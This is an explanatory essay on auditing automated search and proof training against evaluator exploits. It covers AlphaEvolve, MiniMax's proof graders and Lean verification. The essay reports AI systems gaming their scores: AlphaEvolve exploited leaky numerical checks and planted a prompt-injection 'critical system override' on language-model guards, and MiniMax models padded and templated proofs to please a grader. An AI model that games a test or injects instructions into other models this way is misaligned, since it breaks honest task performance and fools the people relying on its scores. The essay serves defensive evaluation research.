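1. Before the run, fix the hidden cases, the code that scores them and the checkpoints, for example after 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. Store the cases and the code where the search can neither read nor change them.
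2. At each checkpoint, save the complete source of the current winner, along with a few high-scoring programs that are not close relatives of it.
3. Score the saved programs after the run has finished, or on a separate machine whose results neither the search nor the people steering it can see.
4. Score the starting program in the same way, and plot both scores for every checkpoint.

The warning in the first step matters because a search that can repair its scoring code can also damage it. One of the scoring scripts in the AIDE² experiment crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent contained a harmless patch for this.

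An auditor who saves only the programs with the top visible score would miss a better program that never ranked first. The starting program also matters because the visible and hidden scores can differ before any selection, as they do in some molecule-design searches. The auditor can also add a checkpoint when the visible score suddenly jumps, as it did in a case at the AI company Poolside. Because the visible score triggers this checkpoint, adding it reveals nothing about the hidden cases.

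The number of hidden cases needed grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. The Hoeffding calculation that gave 185 cases for one program gives 300 for ten checkpoint winners, at the same precision. If the team then releases the checkpoint with the best hidden score, the winner's curse will make that score slightly too high. Hambardzumyan and colleagues avoid this by using one set of cases for the search, another for the final choice and a third for the reported result.

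### Deciding when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers some theoretical guidance on when to stop optimising a proxy. It treats the proxy and the true reward as two directions. If the angle between them is within a known limit, optimisation can stop before any true reward within that limit begins to fall. Stopping there often gives up real gains, because continuing would still improve most of the possible true rewards. For program search, there is also no obvious way to know the angle.

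Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the stopping point to the amount of data used to train the reward model. They show that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons in that data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K far above log M therefore brings no further gain and risks a decline. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of samples should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula closely fit experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The result applies to evaluators that learn from comparisons, but not to fixed tests, which have no M.

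Most program searches therefore need a rule based on measured hidden scores, and the team should write it down before the run. Otherwise it is easy to dismiss a bad result as noise, or to stop at a lucky high point. One possible rule is to stop when the winner's hidden score has been more than two standard errors below the best earlier checkpoint at two checkpoints in a row. For N pass-or-fail tests, if the newer program passes a tests that the older one failed and fails b tests that the older one passed, the standard error of the change is

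√(a + b − (a − b)²/N) / N.

If 12 of 300 tests newly pass and 30 newly fail, the score has fallen by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The decline is nearly three standard errors, so it would count towards stopping.

The team can apply such a rule during the run with little loss of reliability, because the alarm affects only whether the search continues, not what it proposes next. A search with ten planned checkpoints can therefore produce only the ten winners it would have produced without the alarm, and the same 300 cases are still enough to test them. This no longer holds if the team reads the hidden scores and restarts the search with a different prompt.

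A team that saves its checkpoints can let a search run longer, because it can still release the earlier program if the extra computing time turns out to be wasted. If it stops too early, it never finds out what the search would have produced next.

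## AlphaEvolve's mathematical constructions, checked again exactly

A hidden test only estimates how good a program is. In mathematics an auditor can often do better, because a search may return a finite object, such as a list of points or a graph, that a second program can check completely. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with a language model, provides well-documented examples. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, reports its results on 67 problems. The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluators. It explains several of the exploits and repairs but does not count how many problems were affected.

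### Programs that search for constructions

AlphaEvolve mostly ran in what the team calls search mode. Each program it evolves searches for constructions, given the best one so far and a time limit, such as 100 seconds. The program's score is the score of the best construction it finds in that time. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of constructions.

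Every construction that a program tries could hit a flaw in the evaluator, so the search has many more chances to hit one than the number of programs suggests.

However, nobody has to trust or even understand the winning program, because whether a packing of circles is valid doesn't depend on how the search found it.

The team also used a generalizer mode, in which a program must produce a construction for any size n. Checking individual sizes cannot show that such a program always works; that requires a proof. The team had an AI system write the proof in one case, using Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square. One program was optimal on all these grids but inconsistent on other sizes, a clear case of overfitting.

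### A test at grid points and its repair

Many of the problems impose a condition at infinitely many points. For example, a function must never be negative, or a moving object must stay inside a corridor at every moment. The evaluator usually checks only finitely many points, in floating-point arithmetic with about 16 significant digits. The team uses the term "leaky verifier" for an evaluator that accepts invalid constructions.

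Suppose an evaluator tests whether a function is non-negative by calculating it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is exactly zero at all of these points, so it passes. Everywhere else it is negative, and at x = 0.05 it reaches −1. (In floating-point arithmetic the computed values are very slightly below zero, but evaluators normally allow a small tolerance for rounding.)

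The repair uses a limit on how fast the function can change. If its slope never exceeds L in size and the grid points are h apart, the evaluator should require

f(g) ≥ Lh/2 at every grid point g.

Any x between the ends of the grid lies within h/2 of some grid point, and f can fall by at most Lh/2 over that distance. So if f is at least Lh/2 at every grid point, f(x) cannot be negative. In the example, L is 10π, or about 31.4, and h is 0.1, so the evaluator requires a value of at least about 1.57 at each grid point. The function fails because its values there are zero.

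The stricter test also rejects some valid functions. The function 1.2 − sin²(10πx) never falls below 0.2, but its value at the grid points is only 1.2, so it fails too. With a grid ten times finer, the requirement drops to 0.157 and the function passes. A function that touches zero, such as cos²(10πx), can fail on every grid, however fine, and needs a different argument, which in this case is simply that a square is never negative.

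L has to come from the function's formula or from a restriction on which functions the search may propose. An evaluator that estimated the slope from neighbouring grid values would get zero for −sin²(10πx), set the requirement to zero and accept the function again. Random test points would catch this function at once, but they can miss a narrow dip. If a function is negative on a thousandth of the interval, 1,000 random points will all miss it 37% of the time.

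Restricting the search can remove the need for a slope limit. In several problems the team allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. These problems score a function by how it overlaps with a shifted or reflected copy of itself. For step functions, the overlap changes linearly between multiples of the step width, so its largest value occurs at one of those multiples, and checking these finitely many points is enough to find it.

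### Scores that contradicted a theorem

The first problem the team tried had no such restriction. The goal was to find how large the overlap between a function and its shifted copies can be, compared with the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians had already proved that the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator calculated the integrals numerically. In every run, AlphaEvolve eventually exploited this calculation by proposing a highly irregular function that received an impossibly high score.

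A numerical integral can be wrong when the function has narrow spikes at the sample points. For example, a function might equal 1 within 0.001 of each multiple of 0.1 and zero elsewhere. An evaluator that averages its values at 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 would calculate an integral of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, but the true value is 0.02. The team did not rerun the problem. They write that they would now use search mode with bounded step functions, a setup that improved the earlier records on related problems.

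In another problem, the task was to find how few triangles a large graph can have when a fraction ρ of all possible edges is present. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving a point on a chart of triangle density against edge density. The flaw was that the evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under them.

The mathematician Razborov had already proved the minimum triangle density for each edge density. Plotted, these minimums form a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on one arc passes below the curve, through combinations that no graph can achieve. For example, a graph can have half of all possible edges and no triangles, or two thirds of the edges and a triangle density of 0.222. Halfway between them, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, while the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve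 spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum.

The repaired evaluator uses only the bounds that each graph implies for other edge densities. Removing edges creates no triangles, so each graph's triangle density is also an upper bound on the minimum for every smaller ρ. In a graph with n vertices, each added edge completes fewer than n triangles. Adding a fraction δ of the n²/2 possible edges therefore creates at most δn³/2 triangles out of about n³/6 possible ones, so the triangle density rises by at most 3δ.

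From each point, the evaluator therefore draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measures the area below all these lines. In the example, the limit at the halfway point becomes 0.222, which is above the true value of 0.119, and adding more graphs brings it closer to that value. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

In both problems, a theorem exposed the exploit. Most open problems have a wide gap between the best known construction and the proven limit, and an exploit that scores inside that gap looks like a discovery, so the evaluator has to prevent it. One such problem is to find a convex polygon in which every vertex is the same distance from four others. A search can nearly satisfy this condition by crowding four vertices together, because their distances to any other vertex then hardly differ. To stop this, the team fixed the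 polygon's diameter at 1 and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so crowded polygons scored badly. AlphaEvolve found no valid example.

A surprising score can also mean that the researchers were wrong. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the team expected AlphaEvolve to confirm that a certain constant could not be lower than 0.6 for polynomials of degree 5, but the results pointed to about 0.543. The team had overlooked the effect of requiring the roots to add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the inequality with the lower constant.

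### Language models inside the evaluator

Two experiments let the evolved programs call language models while the evaluator was scoring them. In the first, a program had to identify a hidden function. It could pay to see the function's value at a point, or pay more to ask a model that knew the function a simple question. Scoring one program took hundreds of these questions, so the team used a very cheap model.

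This model had instructions never to reveal the function, but certain questions made it do so. When asked whether the function was periodic, for example, it might begin its answer by writing out the formula. The best programs got the formula out of the model as quickly as possible. The team then accepted only "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped programs from getting the formula that way, but the cheap model still gave wrong answers to harder questions. The evolved programs beat those without access to language models, but were less reliable than the team had hoped.

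The second experiment was a logic puzzle. Three doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and a player can ask two yes-or-no questions of three guards. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements.

AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 against guards who follow the rules. It scored only $83, because the models playing the guards could not reliably answer questions of the form "If I asked you whether P is true, would you say yes?" Rewording the questions raised the score to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed prompt injection, text written to override another model's instructions, in the notes it wrote with its code. The final program announced a "critical system override", told every guard to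 answer truthfully, and scored a perfect $110.

The evaluator therefore ranked a correct solution below one that ignored the puzzle's rules. An exact evaluator is possible for this puzzle. If programs had to write their questions as logical formulas, a short piece of ordinary code could apply each guard's rule without error in all 36 arrangements.

### Checking the winner without rounding

For problems about numbers and shapes, rational arithmetic and interval arithmetic avoid the weaknesses of floating point. Rational arithmetic stores every number as an exact fraction. It makes no rounding errors, but it is slow because the fractions get longer with each operation. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for each number and always rounds outwards, so the true value stays between them. An inequality is proved if it holds for the whole interval. If it holds for only part of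 the interval, the calculation must be repeated with more digits.

The 26-circle packing problem shows how an exact recheck can work. Suppose a floating-point search returns circles that overlap each other or cross the square's edge by at most a millionth. An auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Subtract a millionth from every radius. This removes the overlaps and lowers the sum of the radii by only 0.000026.
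2. Convert the centres and radii to fractions. Every floating-point number is already an exact fraction, so this changes nothing.
3. For each of the 325 pairs of circles, check that (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)².
4. For each circle, check that x and y both lie between r and 1 − r.

None of these checks involves a square root, so a computer can do them all exactly. They prove that the packing is valid even if the search and its evaluator had errors.

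For one problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the team compared a fast floating-point evaluator with a slower one that used rational arithmetic. For a related problem, in which AlphaEvolve looked for functions that bound how densely spheres can fill space, they had to use rational arithmetic and extra digits during the search. To keep the evaluation exact when counting how often points lie on lines, the team used only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, which narrowed the search because some arrangements cannot take that form.

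Equations are harder to check than inequalities. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere such that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. This requires an error of exactly zero, but the team accepted any error below 10⁻⁸. Some of the resulting sets are smaller than any known before, but the team describes them only as high-precision candidates. A proof would have to show that an exact solution exists near each candidate, and the team left this for future work.

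The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, up from the previous best of 592. Its numerical error was below about 10⁻²⁰, which was small enough that a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one, and this was done.

The team used a conservative score for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get round the corners of a corridor. A program proposed a path, and the evaluator cut away any part of the object that left the corridor along it. If the evaluator checked only separate positions, an object could pass by crossing a wall between them. The team therefore moved the object in very small steps and counted only the small cells that provably stayed inside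 for the whole path. The best sofa has a volume of at least 1.81 by this count, and the team estimates its true volume at 1.84. The proven volume is less than 2% below that estimate and still exceeds 1.77, the team's estimate for the best earlier design.

An exact check proves only the statement it checks. In a problem about sets of numbers with few distinct sums and products, AlphaEvolve found examples slightly better than a known formula predicts for large sets. The examples were real, but the team concluded that the advantage came from the sets' limited size and would disappear for much larger ones.

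### A fast verifier during the search and brute force at the end

Sometimes an exact check exists but takes too long to run on every candidate. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, met this problem when they used AlphaEvolve to prove that certain tasks are hard for computers. In one of these, MAX-4-CUT, the goal is to colour a graph's vertices with four colours so that as many edges as possible join different colours. They proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a result within a factor of 0.987 of the best possible, improving on 0.9883. (An NP-hard problem has no efficient algorithm unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.)

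The proof needs a gadget, a small graph whose edges encode one equation from a problem already known to be hard. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem. The number of conditions a program must check to verify a gadget grows like k^m, where k is the number of colours and m is the number of variables. The final gadget for four colours has 19 variables, and 4¹⁹ is about 275 billion. At a million checks per second, verifying each candidate of this size would take about three days.

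Nagda and colleagues solved this in three stages:

1. They had AlphaEvolve rewrite the verifier to run faster while still passing a set of correctness tests. The new version was about 10,000 times faster on the final gadget. It used the hardware better and skipped whole groups of conditions once it could rule them out together.
2. They read the new code, because it might have been correct only on the artificial gadgets in the tests.
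3. They used the fast verifier during the search for gadgets, then checked the final gadgets with a simple brute-force program that goes through every condition.

The fast verifier was itself found by a search that selected for speed, so it could have contained an exploit of its own, such as skipping a condition that matters to save time. Nagda and colleagues stress that their theorems do not depend on the fast verifier, because the brute-force check covers the final gadgets completely.

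The brute-force check protects only against the fast verifier accepting a bad gadget, an error that then wastes some computing time. If the fast verifier rejects a good gadget, nobody finds out, and the published theorem is true but weaker than it could have been.

For another result in the same paper, the team wanted graphs with a large cut, which is a division of the vertices into two groups with many edges between them. Finding a graph's largest cut can take exponential time, so AlphaEvolve had to propose a specific cut along with each graph, and the evaluator only had to count the edges that crossed it. That count can be smaller than the largest cut but never larger. With this method and a similar one for a related problem, the team could check graphs with as many as 163 vertices.

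### A bound that does not depend on the optimiser

The same principle works for problems with millions of variables. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They used gradient descent to adjust about 7 million parameters and AlphaEvolve to improve the optimisation program.

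By an earlier theorem, any parameters that satisfy the problem's constraints give a valid bound on ω. The optimiser therefore does not have to find the best solution, and nobody has to trust how it works. But the constraints must hold, because the improvement is only 0.000162 and a small violation could account for all of it.

One quantity in the constraints has no direct formula. It is the largest entropy (a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread) among all distributions with certain fixed marginals, meaning the probabilities of each coordinate taken separately. Dupont and colleagues replace it with an upper limit, which can only make the constraint harder to satisfy. The limit comes from a distribution y that has the required marginals and whose logarithm is within ε of a sum of terms, each depending on one coordinate. For any other distribution p with the same marginals,

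H(p) ≤ −Σ p log y ≤ H(y) + 2ε,

where H is the entropy. The first inequality holds for any two distributions. The second holds because p and y give that sum of terms the same average, so the averages of log y under p and y differ by at most 2ε. An auditor can check y and ε without repeating the optimisation.

A stronger result has since replaced this August 2026 bound. "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof that month that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

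### What happened when other mathematicians used the system

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 outside mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. To guard against exploits, a language model reviewed the evaluator before each experiment for weaknesses that the developers had seen before, and users could first try the evaluator in a small test run.

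The review caught many common weaknesses, but exploits were still frequent once the search was running. One participant said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Another reported a program that created "a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". An evaluator that checked the length of such a list would get whatever number the program had set. Copying the returned items into an ordinary list and counting them there would prevent this.

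The mathematicians coped by running short experiments, checking the results, fixing the evaluator and starting again. They rarely read the winning programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines, and relied mostly on score charts, the constructions and pictures of them. This works well for visible errors, such as an obvious overlap between two shapes, but an overlap of a millionth will not show in a picture.

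Bäuerle and colleagues did not measure how much the review helped. They give no count of exploits and had no comparison group without the review, and they acknowledge that the evidence for their tools is limited. The participants also had no strict limits on computing, so restarting an experiment was less of a burden for them than it would be for most users.

### Google's advice to users

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an undated guide for AlphaEvolve's customers, recommends several safeguards:

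- Search the code for forbidden operations, such as access to the operating system.
- Confirm that the program changed only the part of the code it was allowed to change.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious of programs that finish within microseconds, because they may contain a stored answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see.
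- Use fixed random seeds, and test winners on held-out data after the experiment.

These measures take little effort and are worth using, but each has gaps. The list of forbidden operations would not block the redefined length, which needs only an ordinary class definition. The search can still find a flaw in hidden scoring code, because it needs only the scores. Fixed seeds do not help with floating-point errors, which the guide mentions as a risk, because the same error produces the same false score on every run. Recalculating the winner's score in exact or interval arithmetic would expose the error.

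*Evaluator implementation patterns*, a companion guide from Google Cloud, advises users to calculate scores with ordinary code rather than a language model. This advice fits the experience with the hidden functions and the guards. The guide also recommends partial credit. A program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8, so that the score reflects how close it is, and a program that breaks a constraint should lose points in proportion to the violation.

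Partial credit makes searching easier but can reward invalid results. Google Cloud suggests substantially increasing a penalty's weight if the search ignores it, but that is not always enough. Suppose two circles of radius 0.1 touch, and the radius of one grows by a small amount δ. The sum of the radii rises by δ, while the circles overlap by an area of only about 0.42·δ^1.5. If the penalty is 1,000 times the overlapping area, growing the radius by a millionth adds 0.000001 to the score and the penalty subtracts only about 0.0000004, so the invalid packing scores higher. Making the weight ten times larger makes the range of growth that raises the score a hundred times smaller, but never eliminates it. A team can keep the soft penalty during the search, provided that it repairs the winning packing and checks it exactly before reporting a record.

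## Machine-found proofs: language-model graders and formal checkers

Calculation alone can settle whether a packing of circles is valid, but a proof is harder to score because every step has to follow from the ones before it. Searches for proofs use two kinds of evaluator. A language-model grader reads and scores a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. A formal checker is a program that verifies a proof written in a special programming language. Models have learned to exploit language-model graders during training. Formal checkers are much harder to fool, but they verify only that a proof establishes the exact statement they receive.

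### How a model learned to please its grader

In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how the Chinese company MiniMax trained language models to write proofs for competition problems. In the M2 generation, the model wrote proofs and another language model marked them against a rubric based on a reference solution. Training then made the model more likely to write the kinds of proof that got high marks. This resembles a search loop, except that selection changes the model that proposes the proofs, so an exploit learned on one problem carries over to others.

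The scores looked healthy for several hundred training steps. A closer analysis of the proofs then revealed four exploits:

- Proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. A long proof is more likely to contain the rubric's keywords, and its weak steps are harder to spot.
- Between 70% and 80% of proofs came to share a template of numbered steps and a verification section, even where it made no mathematical sense.
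- Phrases such as "it can be shown" replaced the hardest steps.
- The model picked up the phrasings this grader rewarded and the errors it tended to overlook.

*MaxProof*, MiniMax's own article on the project, reports that the share of proofs scoring at least 0.7 out of 1 from the training grader but at most 0.3 from an independent one rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The problem was much worse among the top-scoring proofs. Chen and colleagues had a second grader mark 30 proofs with perfect training scores, taken from steps 200 to 250, and it judged five correct, 15 partly correct and ten incorrect.

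MiniMax now tracks nine signals during training, including proof length, the spread of templates and the gap between training and evaluation scores. None of them proves exploitation, since a longer proof may be more complete, but if several change together, that is a good reason to start reading the proofs.

Other runs took a similar time to start exploiting the evaluator. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable evaluators, describes an experiment that planted eight biases in language-model judges. Models in training exploited six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

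### A false proof with a perfect mark

One training problem asks whether copies of a tile made of four unit squares can cover a rectangular floor so that every square of the floor lies under the same number of tiles. It asks this for a floor of 2,004 by 2,006 squares and for one of 2,005 by 2,006. A figure showed the tile's shape, but the text given to the model did not include the figure. The model's proof went as follows:

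1. It noted that the shape was missing and listed the possible shapes.
2. It rejected a straight tile because that would work on both floors, and it expected the two answers to differ.
3. It rejected the T, L and S shapes because they gave no "clean" condition, and claimed to have checked them without showing any work.
4. It settled on a 2 × 2 square, for which both sides of the floor must be even, and answered yes for the first floor and no for the second.

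The argument for square tiles can be completed. Suppose each floor square must lie under k tiles, and one row has an odd number of squares. Only tiles that start in the first column can cover it, so k tiles start there. They also cover the second column, so none can start in the second, k must start in the third, and so on. This leaves no tile to cover the last column. But nothing shows that the tile in the figure was a square. Because the figure was missing, the model was able to replace the intended problem with an easier one.

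The training grader gave this proof full marks, and the second grader gave it 0.1 out of 1. Without the figure, no proof of this problem could deserve full marks. An auditor can test for this error by deleting a necessary condition from some problems and counting how often the grader still accepts a proof.

### The second grader's own mistakes

The second grader, which Chen and colleagues call an expert judge, was evidently also a language model, since they describe prompting it. It gave a false reason for its low mark in two of the four cases they print.

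One of these problems calls a positive whole number n unlucky if no whole numbers x and y greater than 1 satisfy

n = (x² − 1)/(y² − 1).

The model claimed that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky, but its only justification was that substitution "leads to contradictions". The second grader offered an incorrect counterexample, 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1). That fraction is 24/3 = 8, and 9 is in fact unlucky. The model's claim is still false, because the odd square 225 equals (26² − 1)/(2² − 1).

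The other problem is about moving coins between six boxes. The second grader's output wrongly stated that a weighted sum of the coins always leaves the same remainder when divided by 2,011, which would make the target impossible. One permitted move takes a coin from the first box and puts two in the second, which changes that sum by 3.

The grader was right to give both proofs low marks, because they skipped steps, but the reasons it gave were less sound. The figures of five, 15 and ten are still estimates from a grader that makes mistakes, and a mathematician should have marked at least some of the 30 proofs.

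*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stronger reference, a panel of three models from different companies that must all agree on each criterion. Because the panel uses the same rubric as the training grader, it can show that the training grader was fooled but cannot detect errors in the rubric. A better second grader may also be fooled. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, models trained against judges that reason at length produced answers that also fooled the gold-standard judge.

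### The four layers of the new grader

For its next generation, M3, MiniMax built a grader with four layers:

| Layer | What it does | Exploit it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Give zero to empty, repetitive, unfinished or overlong answers before any grader reads them | Padding and the crudest templates |
| Rewriting | A separate model removes stock openings, step headings and verification sections | Templates and the grader's favourite phrasings |
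| Three graders | Two mark against the rubric, and one looks for errors without it | Skipped steps surrounded by the right keywords |
| Lowest mark | The lowest of the three marks becomes the score | Any exploit that fools only one or two graders |

The last layer rejects some correct proofs by design. Suppose each grader accepts 10% of false proofs and 90% of correct ones. If their errors were independent, all three would accept only 0.1% of false proofs, but also only 73% of correct ones. In practice the errors are not independent, so the real false-positive rate will be higher than 0.1%. MiniMax accepts the loss of correct proofs because rejecting one wastes a single attempt, while rewarding a false proof trains the model to write more like it.

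*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies the same idea to a single grader, which must accept a proof in all eight of its separate readings. If each reading has a 30% chance of detecting a flaw, using eight readings instead of one reduces the chance of missing it from 70% to about 6%. More readings do not help with a flaw that the grader can never detect.

The wording of the grader's instructions also strongly affects which proofs it accepts. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested one model with different prompts on the same benchmark. With the most lenient prompt, the model accepted 91% of correct proofs, but only 32% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the strictest prompt, 77% of accepted proofs were correct, but the model accepted only 57% of the correct ones. MiniMax found that graders tend to fill gaps in a proof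 and credit the writer for them. Instructing the grader to separate what the proof contains from what the grader inferred brought some of the project's largest gains.

When the finished M3 model searches for proofs, it grades them using the skill it learned from this system. It writes 32 proofs, grades each four times, keeps the lowest mark and revises promising proofs for up to ten rounds. The search stops early only if two proofs have full marks, since a single full mark might be a false positive. The model then picks the winner by comparing proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament.

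The search raised M3's score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad from 27 to 35 out of 42, and on the 2026 USA olympiad from 26 to 36. Nine of the 12 final proofs received full marks, and an expert review found all nine correct. This is encouraging, but nine proofs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 28%. On one problem the tournament chose a proof worth 2 out of 7 over one worth 6, apparently for its style, so the final comparison still had a weakness the layers were meant to remove. Chen and colleagues do not test the layers separately, so the relative value of each layer is unknown.

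### Changing the form and keeping the content

A team can also probe a grader directly. The Evaluator Stress Test, by Akter and colleagues, rests on the idea that a good answer should keep its score when only its layout changes. For each answer, the test produces five versions with a different layout and the same content, for instance with paragraphs turned into bullet points. It produces five more that keep the layout but paraphrase or condense the content. It then calculates

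G = Δ_form / (Δ_form + Δ_content + ε),

where each Δ is the average fall in score and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends mostly on form. In the main analysis, the test flags an answer when G exceeds about 0.6.

In one published example of a good answer, the score falls by 0.08 when the form is changed and by 0.15 when the content is changed, so G is 0.35. In an example of gaming, changing the form lowers the score by 0.31, but changing the content raises it by 0.12. G is then 1.63, which is outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. Treating negative falls as zero would keep G within that range and give the same verdict.

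Akter and colleagues tested their detector on 1,200 human-labelled answers. They report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged answers that were gaming the judge) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of gaming answers that it flagged). The paper presents these figures as overall results, but they equal those of the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The unweighted averages across all eight are about 72% for precision and 76% for recall. If 180 of 1,000 answers were gaming the judge, a detector with those averages would catch 137, miss 43 and raise 53 false alarms. That is accurate enough to decide which answers a person should read, but not to reject answers automatically.

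The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for reinforcement learning in games and simulations. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for six other detectors, none of which changed the form of anything. These figures are therefore weak evidence for the stress test.

The test has been tried on summaries, instructions, refusals and long answers to questions, but not on proofs. Its automatic check that two versions mean the same would be too loose for mathematics, where changing "at most" to "less than" can ruin an argument while barely changing the text. A better content change for proofs is to plant a known error, such as a reversed inequality. A grader that lowers the mark when the headings are removed, but not when the error is planted, is marking presentation.

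An even quicker probe is to submit answers with no content. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) does this with judges that compare a final answer with a reference. One recent model, acting as the judge, accepted the words "Thought process:" as the answer to 1.5% of 471 problems. This audit can be done before any training, but it finds only the exploits that someone thought of trying.

### What Lean's kernel checks

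In Lean, a proof is an expression built from basic logical rules. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", for example, the expression takes the proof of "A and B", extracts its two parts and pairs them in the opposite order. A small program called the kernel checks that each rule applies and that the result is exactly the stated theorem, so a proof's length and confident phrasing don't affect whether it passes. Everything else, including the language model that wrote the proof and Lean's own tools for finding proofs, only produces expressions for the kernel to check.

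Machine searches now widely use Lean as their evaluator. For January 2026 alone, Lean's news page lists proofs of previously open problems posed by Paul Erdős and solutions by a system called AxiomProver to eight of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition.

When the kernel accepts a proof, an auditor still has to check three things: the axioms, the software and the statement.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare a famous conjecture as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands for a missing proof. A built-in command reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms, which allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to choose an element from any non-empty collection, and to treat equivalent objects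 as one. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation.

The checking software could also have a bug, and a search that submits millions of proofs is more likely to find it than a person writing one. Independent kernels reduce this risk. They are separate programs, often in different programming languages, that apply the same logical rules, so a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every one of them. They cannot help if the rules themselves are inconsistent. Lean files can also run programs while they compile, and such a program might add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. A replay addresses this by having the kernel check every definition and theorem again.

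No kernel can tell whether the statement means what its author intended. A small change in wording can make a problem far easier, as the missing figure did. Suppose someone asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, 4 and 7. If 1 counts as a power of each, the answer takes a few lines. For any power x in the combined list, the smaller powers of d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so all the smaller powers together add up to at least

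(x − 1)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = x − 1.

No power therefore exceeds the sum of the smaller ones by more than 1. Adding the powers one at a time then leaves no gaps, so every whole number can be built. If the author meant to exclude 1, the guarantee drops to x − 4 and this argument fails. The numbers 5, 6 and 8 then have no such sum, and the question about large numbers needs a different proof. If the formal statement allowed the easy proof, a search would return it and every kernel would correctly accept it.

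### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he published on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The release also included a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read.

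That same day, Sutherland recorded the results of a series of checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main shared library of mathematics) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. The table combines their checks.

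| Check | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Every source file with the rules of the Lean language | No errors, and dozens of people obtained the same exported proof |
| Axiom list | The axioms behind the five main theorems with Lean's three standard ones | No others |
| Library files | 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 supporting ones with the official copies, byte for byte | Identical |
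| Replay | Every file with the logical rules, again using Lean's kernel | No rejections |
| Independent kernels | The exported proof with the same rules, using separately written programs | All accepted it |
| Statement matching | The theorem in the release with a statement in a new file that imports only Mathlib | Exact match, according to two independent tools |

The check in each row rules out a different way of faking the result. Someone who changed the definition of ζ in a private copy of Mathlib could prove a theorem that looked right but meant something else, and the checks in the third and last rows would both expose this. Two runs were unfinished when Sutherland last updated the page on the day of release. The communities' statement the next day reports that the official kernel had accepted the exported proof and that both matching tools agreed.

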